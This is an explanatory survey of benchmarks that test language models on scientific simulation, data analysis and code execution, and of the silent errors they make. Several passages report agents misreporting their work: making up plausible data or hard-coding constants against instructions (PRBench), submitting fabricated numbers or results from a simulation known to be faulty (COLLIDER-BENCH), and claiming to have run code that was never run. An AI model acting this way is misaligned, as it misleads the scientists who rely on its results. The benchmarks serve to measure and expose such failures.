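| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% | 67% | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% | 66% | 32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 45% | 63% | 30 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 2 |

Grok 4.5 almost always followed the recommendation. GPT-6 Astra nearly matched its perfect score with the original simulator, so at least one recent model can make this judgement well.

About a quarter of the answers that correctly identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. On workload B, Gemini 3.8 Flash found the missing queue, estimated the corrected delay at 2.02 seconds and rightly switched designs. On workload A, it found the same flaw but asserted that the queues would be severe without estimating its size, and abandoned the best design. GPT-6.1 Sol worked out a delay of about 3.03 seconds for workload A and kept the best design.

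Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to look for problems improved its answers only slightly. The model rarely opened the altered code before its first answer. When the researchers told it to compare the code with the system's description, it found the flaw in 166 of 174 answers, up from 112. It then solved 59 of the 87 problems where the recommendation no longer held, up from 34, but only 60 of those where the recommendation still held, down from 76. The average success rate across the two groups rose by five points. Part of the drop in the second group may come from the instruction itself, which hints that something is wrong.

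Reviewing had similarly mixed effects. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 worse, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 worse. The simulator's predictions could also mislead the models. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 89% with only the code, cost figures and settings, but 79% when it also had the predictions.

The test covers one kind of simulator, and its right answers come from the original simulator, which does not perfectly match real hardware. The models also had to estimate the effect of a flaw without running anything. An engineer would normally correct the code and rerun the simulation, as could a model with code execution.

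### When the model sets up the simulation

People also ask models to build and run the simulation themselves. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested this with molecular dynamics, which calculates how atoms move in tiny time steps. The steps must be short enough to follow the fastest vibration. A hydrogen atom bound to oxygen vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so a step is often about 1 femtosecond.

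The benchmark has 200 problems for two widely used programs, LAMMPS and GROMACS. The easy problems ask for quantities such as pressure, and the hard ones ask for quantities such as viscosity, which need a special simulation or curve fitting. An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and edit files, receives a description and starting files. It solves a problem only if every requested quantity is close enough to a reference value from an expert's simulation. Five graduate students each simulated ten systems from the descriptions, and all 95 of their results matched the reference values.

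Kumar and colleagues ran four models in three agent programs, Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands did best, solving 69% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones. Scores depended far more on the model than on the agent program. The four models answered 80% to 90% of multiple-choice questions about the same simulations correctly, so a lack of textbook knowledge does not explain the low scores.

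Many failures produced error messages. In LAMMPS, 47% of the errors came from commands that were valid on their own but together described an incomplete or inconsistent simulation, for example because the forces between some atoms were missing. Another 28% were syntax errors. Stronger models got past these obstacles more often and then failed silently. The table shows how many failed attempts had produced an answer from a run without errors:

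| Model | Share of its failures that came from an error-free run |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% |

Some of these answers came from faulty simulations and others from mistakes in analyzing correct output. To separate these causes, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro correct simulation output for 50 problems and asked them only to calculate the requested quantities. Each model succeeded on 72% of the problems, so analysis alone went wrong in more than a quarter of cases. When the models had to do the whole task, they succeeded on 20% and 44%, respectively.

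The time limit was tight, at five minutes plus three times the length of the expert's run. But on a subset of 50 problems, doubling the five minutes improved the results of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only 4%.

### Simulations that run but are wrong

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, August 2026) measured silent errors more directly. The researchers gave language models written descriptions of machines and asked for programs that simulate them. Each model attempted 1,000 of the simpler tasks, which included pendulums, vehicles and slider-cranks (mechanisms that link a piston to a rotating shaft). These tasks were made from 50 templates with varying masses, lengths and other values. The researchers compared each simulation with an expert's version, checking how the parts were connected, whether properties such as mass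 were right, and whether the parts moved in the same way.

| Model | Did not run to the end | Ran but failed a check |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the top eight open-weight models | 9.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 8.3% |

Better models produced fewer crashes and fewer silent errors, but only the crashes almost disappeared. When a simulation by Claude Opus 4.8 failed, it nearly always looked like a success.

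Gerstmayr and colleagues describe the 17.1% as simulations with physical errors that are hard to detect, but the figure is probably somewhat too high. Among the open-weight models, 77.5% of the simulations reproduced the expert's motion, and about 12.6% ran but gave a different motion. The rest of the 17.1%, or 4.5% of the simulations, moved correctly but failed another check, and some of those checks can reject a valid simulation. For example, a spring and a damper can be modeled as one component or two without changing the physics. For Claude Opus 4.8, only 3.6% of the simulations ran and gave a different motion.

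The researchers report that the best commercial model found about as many errors in the experts' task descriptions and reference solutions as it made itself on the simpler tasks.

Harder tasks required models to design flexible parts in three dimensions and then assemble them. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 65.4% of these, and six open-weight models averaged 24.6%. In one task, the model had to stand a table on the ground. The table's origin was at the center of the tabletop, so the model had to raise it by the leg height plus half the tabletop's thickness. Many models used only the leg height, which leaves the feet slightly below the floor. The simulation can still run, and its output doesn't show that the table is misplaced.

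The open-weight models mostly ran without reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 81.1% to 86.0% on the simpler tasks, but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 82.1% to 77.9%.

### Wrong formulas and simpler substitutes

Models have more room for such errors when they must write the simulation method as well as the inputs. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the numbers in 30 published physics papers by writing the code from scratch. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for its code and 21% for the accuracy of its results. Its overall score was 34% because accuracy counted most. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers.

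The most common problem was a small mistake in a formula that the agent had described correctly, such as a wrong sign or a missing factor. In a simulation of a laser pulse, one agent left out a step that reorders the data before a Fourier transform, a calculation that converts frequencies into a signal over time. The code still ran normally, but the pulse moved by 500 femtoseconds, out of the output's time window, leaving intensities of practically zero there.

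Agents also replaced a difficult method with an easier one. One task was to simulate an atomic nucleus, in which the particles and the forces on them affect each other, so the program must repeat the calculation until the two are consistent. The agent used fixed forces instead. It got the total binding energy and radius nearly right, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the benchmark allowed an error of 0.5 million. Someone who checked only the total energy and radius would have accepted the simulation.

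In other tasks, the calculation converged on a wrong solution, for instance because the agent chose a bad starting point or step size. A small residual does not rule this out, because some equations have several solutions and only one describes the system being simulated. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never tested their code on a simple case with a known answer, which would have caught many of these errors. When a simulation failed, some agents made up plausible data instead. In one case, the scripts plotted curves from a decay formula with hard-coded constants, although the instructions forbade this.

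The benchmark dates from March 2026, and the models it tested are well behind the current ones, so its scores probably understate what agents can do now.

### Right shape, wrong total

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, search for new particles by counting collisions of a certain kind. To interpret the counts, they simulate how many a theory predicts. Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIDER-BENCH*, asked agents to reproduce ten of these predictions from four published searches. An agent had to simulate the collisions and the detector, apply the search's selection rules, and report the expected number of collisions in each range of a measured quantity. The public software only approximates what the experiment used, and the published searches omit some details, so the agents had to fill gaps with their own judgement.

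The researchers kept the reference values out of the agents' files and scored each answer by its distance from them:

d = √[ sum of (predicted − reference)² ÷ sum of reference² ]

If the reference values are 10, 20 and 10 and an agent predicts 12, 24 and 12, each prediction is 20% too high and d is 0.2. Predicting all zeros gives d = 1.

To set a pass mark, a physicist first did the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7. The model wrote most of the code, while the physicist chose the next step, checked whether results were plausible and decided which production rates to use. Their worst result had a distance of 0.33, which became the pass mark. Agents working alone for up to 2.5 hours per task rarely met it. Averaged over three attempts, GPT-5.5's distance was below 0.33 on three of the ten tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7's was on two.

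The comparison gives the physicist an advantage because the supervised work included checking results against reference values, which the agents working alone could not do. Part of the gap may come from knowing that a result was wrong rather than from better physics. Agents might do considerably better if they had known results to check against, but a scientist simulating something new has none.

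The agents were much better at the shape of the distribution than at its total. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average distance of 11.3. When Faroughy and colleagues rescaled the predictions and the reference so that each added up to 1, the distance fell to 0.04. The model had spread the events across the ranges almost perfectly but predicted about twelve times too many of them. The total comes from a separate multiplication:

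expected events = size of the dataset × production rate × share of the relevant decays × share of simulated events that pass the selection

A wrong production rate multiplies every value by the same factor without changing the shape of the curve. Some agents used the rate for a different process or particle mass, and others calculated the right rate but never applied it to the final result. The plot looks convincing unless the reader knows roughly how high the curve should be.

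The correct values were also available in public records, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 check whether each answer came from a real simulation. Of 364 runs, it judged 87% genuine and 6% fabricated, and another 6% had no valid result. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, produced most of the fabrications. Numbers can also come from a real simulation that the agent knows is wrong. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the simulated detector was registering a particle that should have been invisible and corrected the mistake. The new simulation did not finish in time, and the submitted numbers came from the faulty one.

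### Experiments on a simulator that already works

Language models can do better when they only choose the inputs to a simulator that experts have already built. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) worked with the drug company AstraZeneca, using a simulator of crystallisation, a step in making medicines. Several agents based on GPT-4o worked out what a user wanted, proposed a change and tested it by altering one input while keeping the others fixed. Ordinary software ran the simulations.

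In one example, a user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. Without the simulator, GPT-4o suggested slowing the cooling from 5.25 to about 3 °C per hour, because slower cooling may give crystals more time to grow. The full system simulated both rates, found larger crystals at 5.25, and advised cooling even faster. Correcting plausible guesses like this one is the main benefit of running the experiment.

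Two senior specialists rated the answers on five tasks. The full system averaged 4.1 out of 5 for correctness and 4.2 for usefulness, while the versions without a simulator scored below 3. Simulations confirmed 76% of the system's hypotheses, although this figure seems to come from only 17 simulations. The specialists judged 94% of the system's simulations to be appropriate, but the system ran only 64% of those they thought necessary.

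This is a small study with a 2024 model, and newer models would probably plan their experiments better. The specialists judged the answers from experience, not laboratory tests, so the results also depend on the simulator being right. In the crystal example, the answer compares only two cooling rates, 3 and 5.25 °C per hour, and recommends a rate above both. One more simulation could have shown whether the crystals keep growing larger at that rate.

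## How much does it help to let the model write and run code?

When a model adds up an hour of detector readings itself, one skipped reading or missed carry makes the total wrong. A short program adds them without either mistake. The benefit depends on the task. In tests from 2026, running code added about one percentage point on textbook problems and 30 points on counting problems with large, exact answers. On one time-series test, one model did worse with code.

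### From question to program to answer

Suppose the physicist with the possibly radioactive sample has saved the 24 counts in a file called counts.csv. Each line gives the run ("background" or "sample") and one count. With code execution, the model gets from the question to an answer in five steps:

1. The model receives the question and the name of the file. The readings themselves stay in the file.
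2. The model writes a program, such as the one below.
3. An interpreter, the software that carries out Python programs, runs it on an ordinary computer.
4. The printed output returns to the model as text. Here it is a small table with 12 readings and a total of 1,200 for the background, and 12 readings and a total of 1,320 for the sample.
5. The model writes another program, for instance to work out the uncertainty, or answers the question.

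```
import pandas as pd
d = pd.read_csv("counts.csv")
print(d.groupby("run")["counts"].agg(["count", "sum"]))
```

If the program crashes, the model gets an error message instead of the table. The model can then keep rewriting the program until it runs, as OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* explains. But a program that adds up the wrong column also runs, so the model gets no error message.

When the model writes and runs code, the computer does most of the reading and calculating. The model still has to read the output, but that is four numbers instead of 24, or instead of the 86,400 in a day of pump readings. It also has to know how the file stores the data, such as whether a comma separates two columns or marks a decimal point, or how the bytes are laid out in a raw radio capture.

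A model that runs code still has to choose the calculation and judge the result. The interpreter will correctly compute a poorly chosen comparison, and the model has to decide whether an excess of 2.4 standard deviations is enough to call a sample radioactive.

A model that can run code doesn't always do so. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude answers some requests without running code, and in borderline cases users who want a calculation run as code should ask for it explicitly.

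### Why running the program matters

The method dates from 2022 and 2023, when Gao and colleagues developed program-aided language models (PAL) and Chen and colleagues developed a similar method, Program of Thoughts. In both, a model writes its reasoning as a Python program and an interpreter does the arithmetic. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, PAL leaves the model only the task of breaking the problem into executable steps.

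There are two possible reasons why this works. Writing a program might make a model reason more carefully, or the benefit might come entirely from the interpreter. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two with 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks. Six models solved each problem in three ways:

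| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reason in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| Write a program and work out its output without running it | 17.4% |
| Write a program and let Python run it | 48.8% |

Having the model write a program made almost no difference unless Python ran it. In 33.1% of cases, Python got the right answer from a program whose output the model had worked out incorrectly. The model was right and Python wrong in only 1.6% of cases, mostly because a wrong program rarely leads to a right answer, whether Python or the model works out its output.

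Even with Python, the models got more than half of the problems wrong. They were small or older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. Tong and colleagues also tested some stronger models on a subset of the problems and found broadly the same pattern.

### Coding agents on time series

Measurements are a harder test of code execution, because questions about them often don't specify a calculation. Rechtorík and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests. TimeSeriesExam has 746 questions on patterns, noise, anomalies and causes, and TSFU has 2,000 on features such as trends and sudden changes in volatility. A model received the numbers as text, only through Python, or both ways. With Python, it could run any number of programs before answering.

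| Test and model | Numbers as text | Python only | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| TimeSeriesExam, Qwen3-Next 80B | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| TSFU, gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |

The researchers report a gain of up to 10% from code, which matches the 10-point difference on TSFU between using text alone and using both text and code. On TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b gained 12.7 points. Even with the best setup, 22% of answers were wrong on one test and 34% on the other.

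Qwen3-Next did worse with Python alone than with the numbers as text, which the researchers attribute to weak coding skills. Code execution therefore helps only if the model can write suitable programs.

Python helped gpt-oss-120b partly by letting it finish more of its answers. The researchers limited it to 30,000 tokens of output. On TimeSeriesExam, it used an average of 13,340 tokens per question with the numbers as text and hit the limit on 26.8% of questions, compared with 4,036 tokens and 4.2% with Python. A higher limit might have narrowed the gap. But on TSFU, it hit the limit on only 5.8% of questions with the numbers as text, and Python alone added 7.4 points.

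Whether Python helped gpt-oss-120b on TSFU depended on the question:

| Type of question | Numbers as text | Python only |
|---|---|---|
| Is the series stationary (does its behaviour stay the same over time)? | 28.0% | 46.0% |
| How does its volatility change? | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Does it have a trend? | 88.0% | 96.5% |
| Does it contain anomalies? | 74.0% | 65.0% |
| Does it have an abrupt break? | 52.0% | 44.0% |

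Assessing stationarity and volatility requires statistics over many readings, which are tedious to compute without code. An anomaly, such as a 24.1 among pressure readings near 2.4, can be obvious from reading the numbers, but a model that can access them only through Python has to test for it.

One of the failures shows the same weakness. An agent with Python had to say how the period of a square wave, which jumps between two levels, changed over time. Its program looked for sign changes and found none in the second half of the series, so the agent concluded that the wave had stopped. But a wave can keep jumping between two levels without crossing zero, and the pattern did change later in the series. The agent had received only the positions of the sign changes, not the readings.

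Agents with both the numbers and Python could fall back on the numbers. They based about 5% of their answers on something other than code, usually the raw data, and got 59.3% of these right. That is below their overall score of 68.8%, but agents with only Python got 42.0% right, close to guessing, when they didn't rely on code. The researchers used another model to classify the agents' reasoning. It agreed with human labels 90.3% of the time on 36 examples, so these shares are approximate.

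### Textbook problems with an executed answer

The model's task was clearer in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built AtmosCoder-Bench from 436 problems in 13 textbooks on subjects such as cloud physics, air quality and atmospheric dynamics. A typical problem gives a city's size, wind speed and emissions, and the model has to work out the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air.

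The model writes a Python function called solve(), and only the value it returns counts. An answer is correct if every requested quantity is within 5% of the reference value. If the code doesn't run, the model receives the error message and can try again, up to five attempts in total. If the code runs but returns a wrong number, the model can't revise it. For the reference values, the researchers used the textbook's answer where one existed, and otherwise required three models from different companies to agree. An expert also rederived every calculation.

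GPT-5.5 with reasoning did best, at 97.6%, and Qwen 2.5 72B did worst, at 41.1%. The researchers also had some of the models answer the same problems directly, without running code:

| Model | With code | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, reasoning | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 90.8% | 88.1% |
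| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, no reasoning | 79.4% | 80.3% |

Letting models run code changed their scores by between −1.4 and +3.0 points, about one point on average. Reasoning helped more, adding 6.8 points to GPT-5.5's score when it could run code. Most of these problems involve a few numbers and a few formulas, which strong models can handle without code, and small arithmetic errors can fall within the 5% tolerance.

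Answers with code used about a third fewer tokens than direct answers. GPT-5.5 with reasoning also failed to return a direct answer seven times because its working exceeded the output limit. These failures account for about a quarter of the two-point gap between its direct answers and its answers with code. All seven were on three long problems, which it solved with code. The longest program, for a problem with 11 parts, had fewer than 40 lines.

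### Problems that need repeated steps

Direct answers sometimes stop too early when a calculation has to repeat until it settles. One problem in AtmosCoder-Bench concerns charged particles in an electric field. A particle with one charge and a diameter of 100 nanometres drifts at a certain speed, and the model has to find the diameter at which a particle with two charges drifts at the same speed. The equation is

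2 × C(D) ÷ D = C(100) ÷ 100

where C is a correction for how easily small particles slip between air molecules. The correction depends on D, the diameter that the model is trying to find, so there is no formula that gives D directly.

A simple method is to guess D, calculate C for that guess, use C to calculate a new D, and repeat. If C stayed the same, doubling the charge would double the diameter, so 200 nanometres is a natural first guess. The next values are about 130, 167, 144, 157 and 149, slowly settling near the correct answer of 151.6 nanometres. A program can repeat the step a hundred times almost instantly.

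In one set of direct answers, GPT-5.5 without reasoning gave 178.7 nanometres, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 161.8 and Qwen 3.6 27B gave 160.0, all more than 5% too high. GPT-5.5 with reasoning carried the calculation far enough and gave 151.7.

This example exaggerates the difference. Across 18 attempts with each method, the models solved the problem 12 times directly and 13 times with code. In other attempts they did repeat the steps by hand, and some of their programs were wrong.

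The gap was larger on a problem about water vapour near a cloud droplet. Vapour moves from moist air to drier air, so the formula has a minus sign: flow = −D × gradient, where D measures how fast vapour spreads. Several models wrote the formula correctly and then reported the size of the flow without its sign. Models kept the sign in 6 of 18 attempts when they answered directly and in 14 of 18 when they wrote programs. The interpreter evaluates the formula as written, so a program can only lose the sign if the model leaves it out of the code. Qwen 3.6 27B did this in one attempt, after writing the correct formula in a comment.

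### Errors that code leaves in place

Ran and colleagues also changed one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual method no longer applied. The weakest of nine model configurations failed 36% of the altered problems whose originals it had solved, and the strongest failed 3%. The 3% figure is probably too low, because GPT-5.5 proposed most of the changes and the researchers kept only problems that a leading model could solve.

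In the main benchmark, only 2 of 48 attempts succeeded on a problem about smoke spreading on an overcast night. The problem specified which set of coefficients to use. GPT-5.5 with reasoning stated that it was using them, but its program contained a different set. The interpreter ran the calculation correctly and the stated method looked right, so a user would have to read the code to find the mistake.

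Models can also claim to have run code when they haven't. The researchers found ten such responses, eight from ClimateGPT, an older model for climate research, and two from Qwen 3.6 27B. In one, ClimateGPT wrote a check in code and reported a result of 1,500,000. When the researchers ran the code, it returned 0.000005, the correct answer. They found no such claims from the leading models, but they searched only the final responses, and only for certain phrases. A user can rule out this problem by checking that the software shows a program and its output separately from the model's text.

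### How multiple choice inflates the scores

Many tests of calculation use multiple choice, which doesn't require an exact calculation. Ran and colleagues measured the effect of this format with 670 problems from an earlier benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench. The models chose among four options in one version and had to calculate the answer with code, without seeing the options, in the other. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% with the options and 49.6% without them.

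Some of that gap comes from lucky guesses and strict scoring, so the researchers corrected for both. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right, which they removed with this formula:

corrected score = (score − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25)

This lowers GPT-5.5's multiple-choice score to 73.5%. Accepting calculated answers within 20% instead of 5% raises its score on those answers to 53.0%, leaving a gap of 20.5 points. Across six models, the gap was 20 to 39 points.

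Faulty reference answers caused another part of the gap. After the researchers removed 19 of the 67 problem templates, the gap was 12 to 27 points for the three models they could recheck. Multiple choice therefore overstated the models' ability by somewhere between 12 and 39 points.

In the responses, this happened when a model calculated a wrong value, noticed that it wasn't among the options and chose the nearest one. Someone with a detector log has no options to check a wrong total against. The time-series tests above were also multiple choice, but many of their options describe a pattern instead of giving a number, so the inflation there could be larger or smaller.

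### Counting in diagrams

Code helped much more in *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026), which studied questions about diagrams. Many of the diagrams are grids of points joined by lines. One question is how many routes lead from one corner to the opposite corner without visiting a point twice. Another is how many spanning trees the diagram has. A spanning tree is a set of lines that connects all the points without forming a loop. A square with four points and four lines has four spanning trees, because removing any one line breaks the loop and leaves the points connected.

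The main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low reasoning setting, answered 63% of 392 questions correctly without code and 93% with it. In 115 of the 144 wrong answers without code, the model had first written down the diagram's contents correctly, so reading the diagrams wasn't the main problem.

A diagram with only 20 points can have 324,268 spanning trees, and only the exact count is correct. Without code, the odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 2.38 each time the answer became ten times larger. At that rate, a model that is right half the time at one size is right only about 7% of the time when the answer is 1,000 times larger. Among answers of a million or more, the main model got 2 of 292 right.

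Spanning trees also have a shortcut that suits a computer. It starts with a table that has a row and a column for each point. The diagonal holds the number of lines at each point, and every pair of joined points gets a −1. After removing one row and the matching column, the determinant of the table, a standard calculation in algebra, is the number of spanning trees. For the square, that is the determinant of

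| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 |

which is 2 × (4 − 1) − 2 = 4. For a grid of 36 points, the table has 35 rows, and the usual method takes roughly 14,000 multiplications. A program does them in a fraction of a second. Without code, none of the models in the study got a single one of these counts right in 288 attempts. Naming the right theorem in the prompt didn't help, since the models usually knew it but couldn't carry out the calculation.

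Running code helped by one or two points on AtmosCoder-Bench and by 30 on the diagram questions, mostly because AtmosCoder-Bench has short calculations and accepts answers within 5%, while the diagram questions often need thousands of steps and an exact result. The low reasoning setting explains some of the rest of the difference. At the high setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy without code rose from 69% to 92% on one group of hard questions and from 67% to 83% on another. But it used about 27,400 tokens per question, compared with 1,700 at the low setting with code.

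Larger grids, with 49 to 100 points, moved the difficulty from calculating to reading:

| Method | Questions solved, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No code | 0 |
| Code, with the diagram as an image | 6 |
| Code, with an exact list of the lines as text | 57 |

When the model read a diagram from an image, it tended to miss horizontal lines, so its program ran a correct count on the wrong diagram. A second reading of the same image mostly repeated the mistakes. When Liu also gave the model a rotated copy and had it recheck every disagreement, it read 86 of 96 new grids perfectly, compared with 57 for two readings of the upright image. A model that reads values off a plot and types them into a program can make the same kind of mistake, which is another reason to let the program open the original data file.

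### When code helps most

Code helps most when a calculation covers many items, needs an exact answer or repeats many steps. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Liu and Ran (2026) measured how the gain grows with the number of steps. They gave models word problems with two to six arithmetic operations on numbers of three to six digits. The models either wrote out the solution in words or wrote a program in Lean, a language mainly used for mathematical proofs.

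With its reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 96% of the two-operation problems in words and 99% with a program. On six-operation problems, it solved 80% in words and 96% with a program, so the gain from using a program grew from 3 percentage points to 16.

The gap was much wider for Qwen3 8B, a small model that the researchers had trained further for these problems. On problems with six-digit numbers, its score when solving in words fell from 69% with two operations to 11% with six, while its score when writing Python stayed at 86% or higher. But the main experiment limited solutions in words to 256 tokens, too few to write out several long multiplications, so the model would probably have done better in words with more room.

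Writing a program only helps if the model can work out what the program should contain. On problems with four operations, about 96% of the programs from the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, ran, but only 44% gave the right answer. On problems with two operations, 86.5% gave the right answer.

A program that adds up a log is easier for a model to write than one that solves these word problems, because it handles every reading the same way. The three-line program for the radioactive sample would work just as well on a million readings. The earlier estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol suggests that without code, even a strong model would nearly always add up ten readings correctly but would probably get the total wrong for an hour of readings taken once a second.

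The required precision matters too. A small error in an average is harmless to an operator who only wants to know whether a pump runs at about 70 or about 90 degrees, but not to a physicist whose result depends on a small difference between two totals.

Code helps less when the hard part is noticing something odd or deciding what to calculate. For common calculations, the model can call tested code instead of writing its own. For open questions about a long log, the results of Rechtorík and colleagues suggest giving the model some raw readings as well as Python. A program can print the few dozen readings around a suspicious moment, so the model can check them without having the whole log in its context window.

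## Which errors remain when the code runs?

A program can run without an error message and still give a wrong result. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such silent errors occur when a model analyses data files. DS-STAR, an agent that writes code and repeatedly checks its own plan, scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks. In 405 of those, more than a third of all tasks, it returned a wrong result that looked normal. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is well behind the strongest models, so a stronger model would probably make fewer silent errors.

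An error can enter at six points between the question and the answer. Here is an example of each, using the physicist's file of 24 counts:

| Where the error enters | Example |
|---|---|
| The model runs no code | It adds up the counts itself and skips one |
| The program uses the wrong data | It mistakes the first reading for a column name |
| The method is wrong | It compares the highest reading of each run instead of the totals |
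| The arithmetic is unstable | It subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses the digits that differ |
| The model miscopies the output | The program prints an excess of 120 counts and the model reports 102 |
| The conclusion does not follow | The model calls 2.4 standard deviations proof of radioactivity |

### The model runs no code

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small open models a calculator and 4,000 arithmetic problems. They first had each model attempt every problem ten times without the calculator, and counted the model as needing it for any problem it got wrong at least once.

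| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Share of these where the model did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 578 | 24% |
| Qwen3 4B | 834 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,623 | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,085 | 75% |

The definition is strict, so a model could often have been right without the calculator. Still, the models' internal values often indicated a need for it. Most of the mismatches arose later, when a model answered directly despite that signal or used the calculator when its internal values indicated no need.

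Larger models also don't always use tools when they would help. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), GPT-5.5 skipped many calculator calls that would have corrected its answers to word problems. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), a test with medical formulas, most models ran Python less than once per task on average, while Claude Opus 4.5 ran it about four times. A calculator can also make answers worse. On the word problems in *To Call or Not to Call*, Llama 3.2 corrected 10 answers with it but got 219 wrong that had been right.

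### The program uses the wrong data

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a typical case. The task was to average the Kp index, a measure of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, using three files of 8,760 hourly readings each. The files had no header row, so the program read the first row of data as column names. When it joined the tables, the result had 260 times as many rows as it should have, but Python raised no error. A rule that flags any step that increases the number of rows more than fivefold caught the mistake.

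The physicist could have the same problem. If counts.csv had no column names and the program picked its columns by position, it would lose the first background reading, 98. The background total would fall from 1,200 to 1,102, and the excess would rise from 120 to 218, which is 4.4 standard deviations instead of 2.4.

Yan and colleagues give a similar example. An agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every entry in one with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows. They built a system that checks each step against what it has recorded about the data, and it cut the silent errors from 405 to 289. Among the results that the agents delivered, the share with a faulty transformation, such as the 25-row table, fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but the share based on the wrong selection of data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can easily detect 25 rows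 where there should be five, but detecting that the user meant a different set of readings is much harder.

Better information about the data can reduce wrong answers. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested agents on figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, under four conditions. In the worst condition, 46 of the 71 programs that ran gave a wrong answer, 39 of them because they had selected the wrong rows. In the best condition, 18 of the 87 programs that ran gave a wrong answer, and most of those had the wrong unit or table layout. Retrying helped only when a program failed visibly.

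### Radio recordings with several transmitters

Raw measurements are harder than tables because the file doesn't name the things the model has to measure. *EMRB* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 200 problems about simulated radio recordings. Each recording is a list of 32,768 or 65,536 samples in which two to seven transmitters are active at once. The model receives the file name and the questions, then has up to 15 turns to write Python, run it and read the output. A program scores the answers.

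The problems come in five levels of 40. These are the average scores of the 14 models and the best score at each level:

| Level | What the model has to do | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic measurement | Find the frequency and strength of each signal | 84.9% | 95.8% |
| 2. Signal processing | Choose a suitable way to measure | 72.3% | 88.7% |
| 3. Communication theory | Work out quantities such as the data rate | 68.7% | 93.2% |
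| 4. Several signals | Measure three to five signals in a crowded band | 53.1% | 84.8% |
| 5. System design | Survey the band and design a new link for it | 21.2% | 39.8% |

Across all levels, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 78.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B lowest, at 24.1%. Running code more often didn't necessarily raise scores. Grok 4.5 came within about a point of GPT-5.5 but ran code 12.6 times per problem, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5.5. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do considerably better.

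Even the score for basic measurement overstates how well models measure. At that level, the prompt already lists the signals and their approximate frequencies, and models can earn 61 of the 100 points by restating the prompt, doing simple arithmetic or using general knowledge. On the 39 points that depend on the recording, scores ranged from 18.7% to 92.9%.

At the second level, a working program can easily answer the wrong question. Engineers define the width of a signal in several ways. In one recording, a signal is about 250 kilohertz wide between its half-power points, but about 325 kilohertz wide if the band has to contain 99% of its power. A program that computes the first width when the second is required runs without errors, but its answer is about 23% too low.

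### Are the missing points attainable?

Zhang, Ji and colleagues checked whether the problems at the hardest level were unfair, for example because the signals were too faint to recover, which could explain the low scores. When they ran the correct answers through the scoring program, the answers received full marks at every level. They also combined the best result that any of the 14 models had achieved on each item. This combined score was at least 98.8% of the points at each of the first four levels, but only 53.2% at the fifth.

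For the fifth level, the researchers wrote a conventional signal-processing program of about 1,000 lines that used only the recording and the text of the question. It scored 75.7%, compared with 39.8% for the best model. The program skipped parts worth 18 points and earned 92% of the rest, so most of the points the best model missed are attainable.

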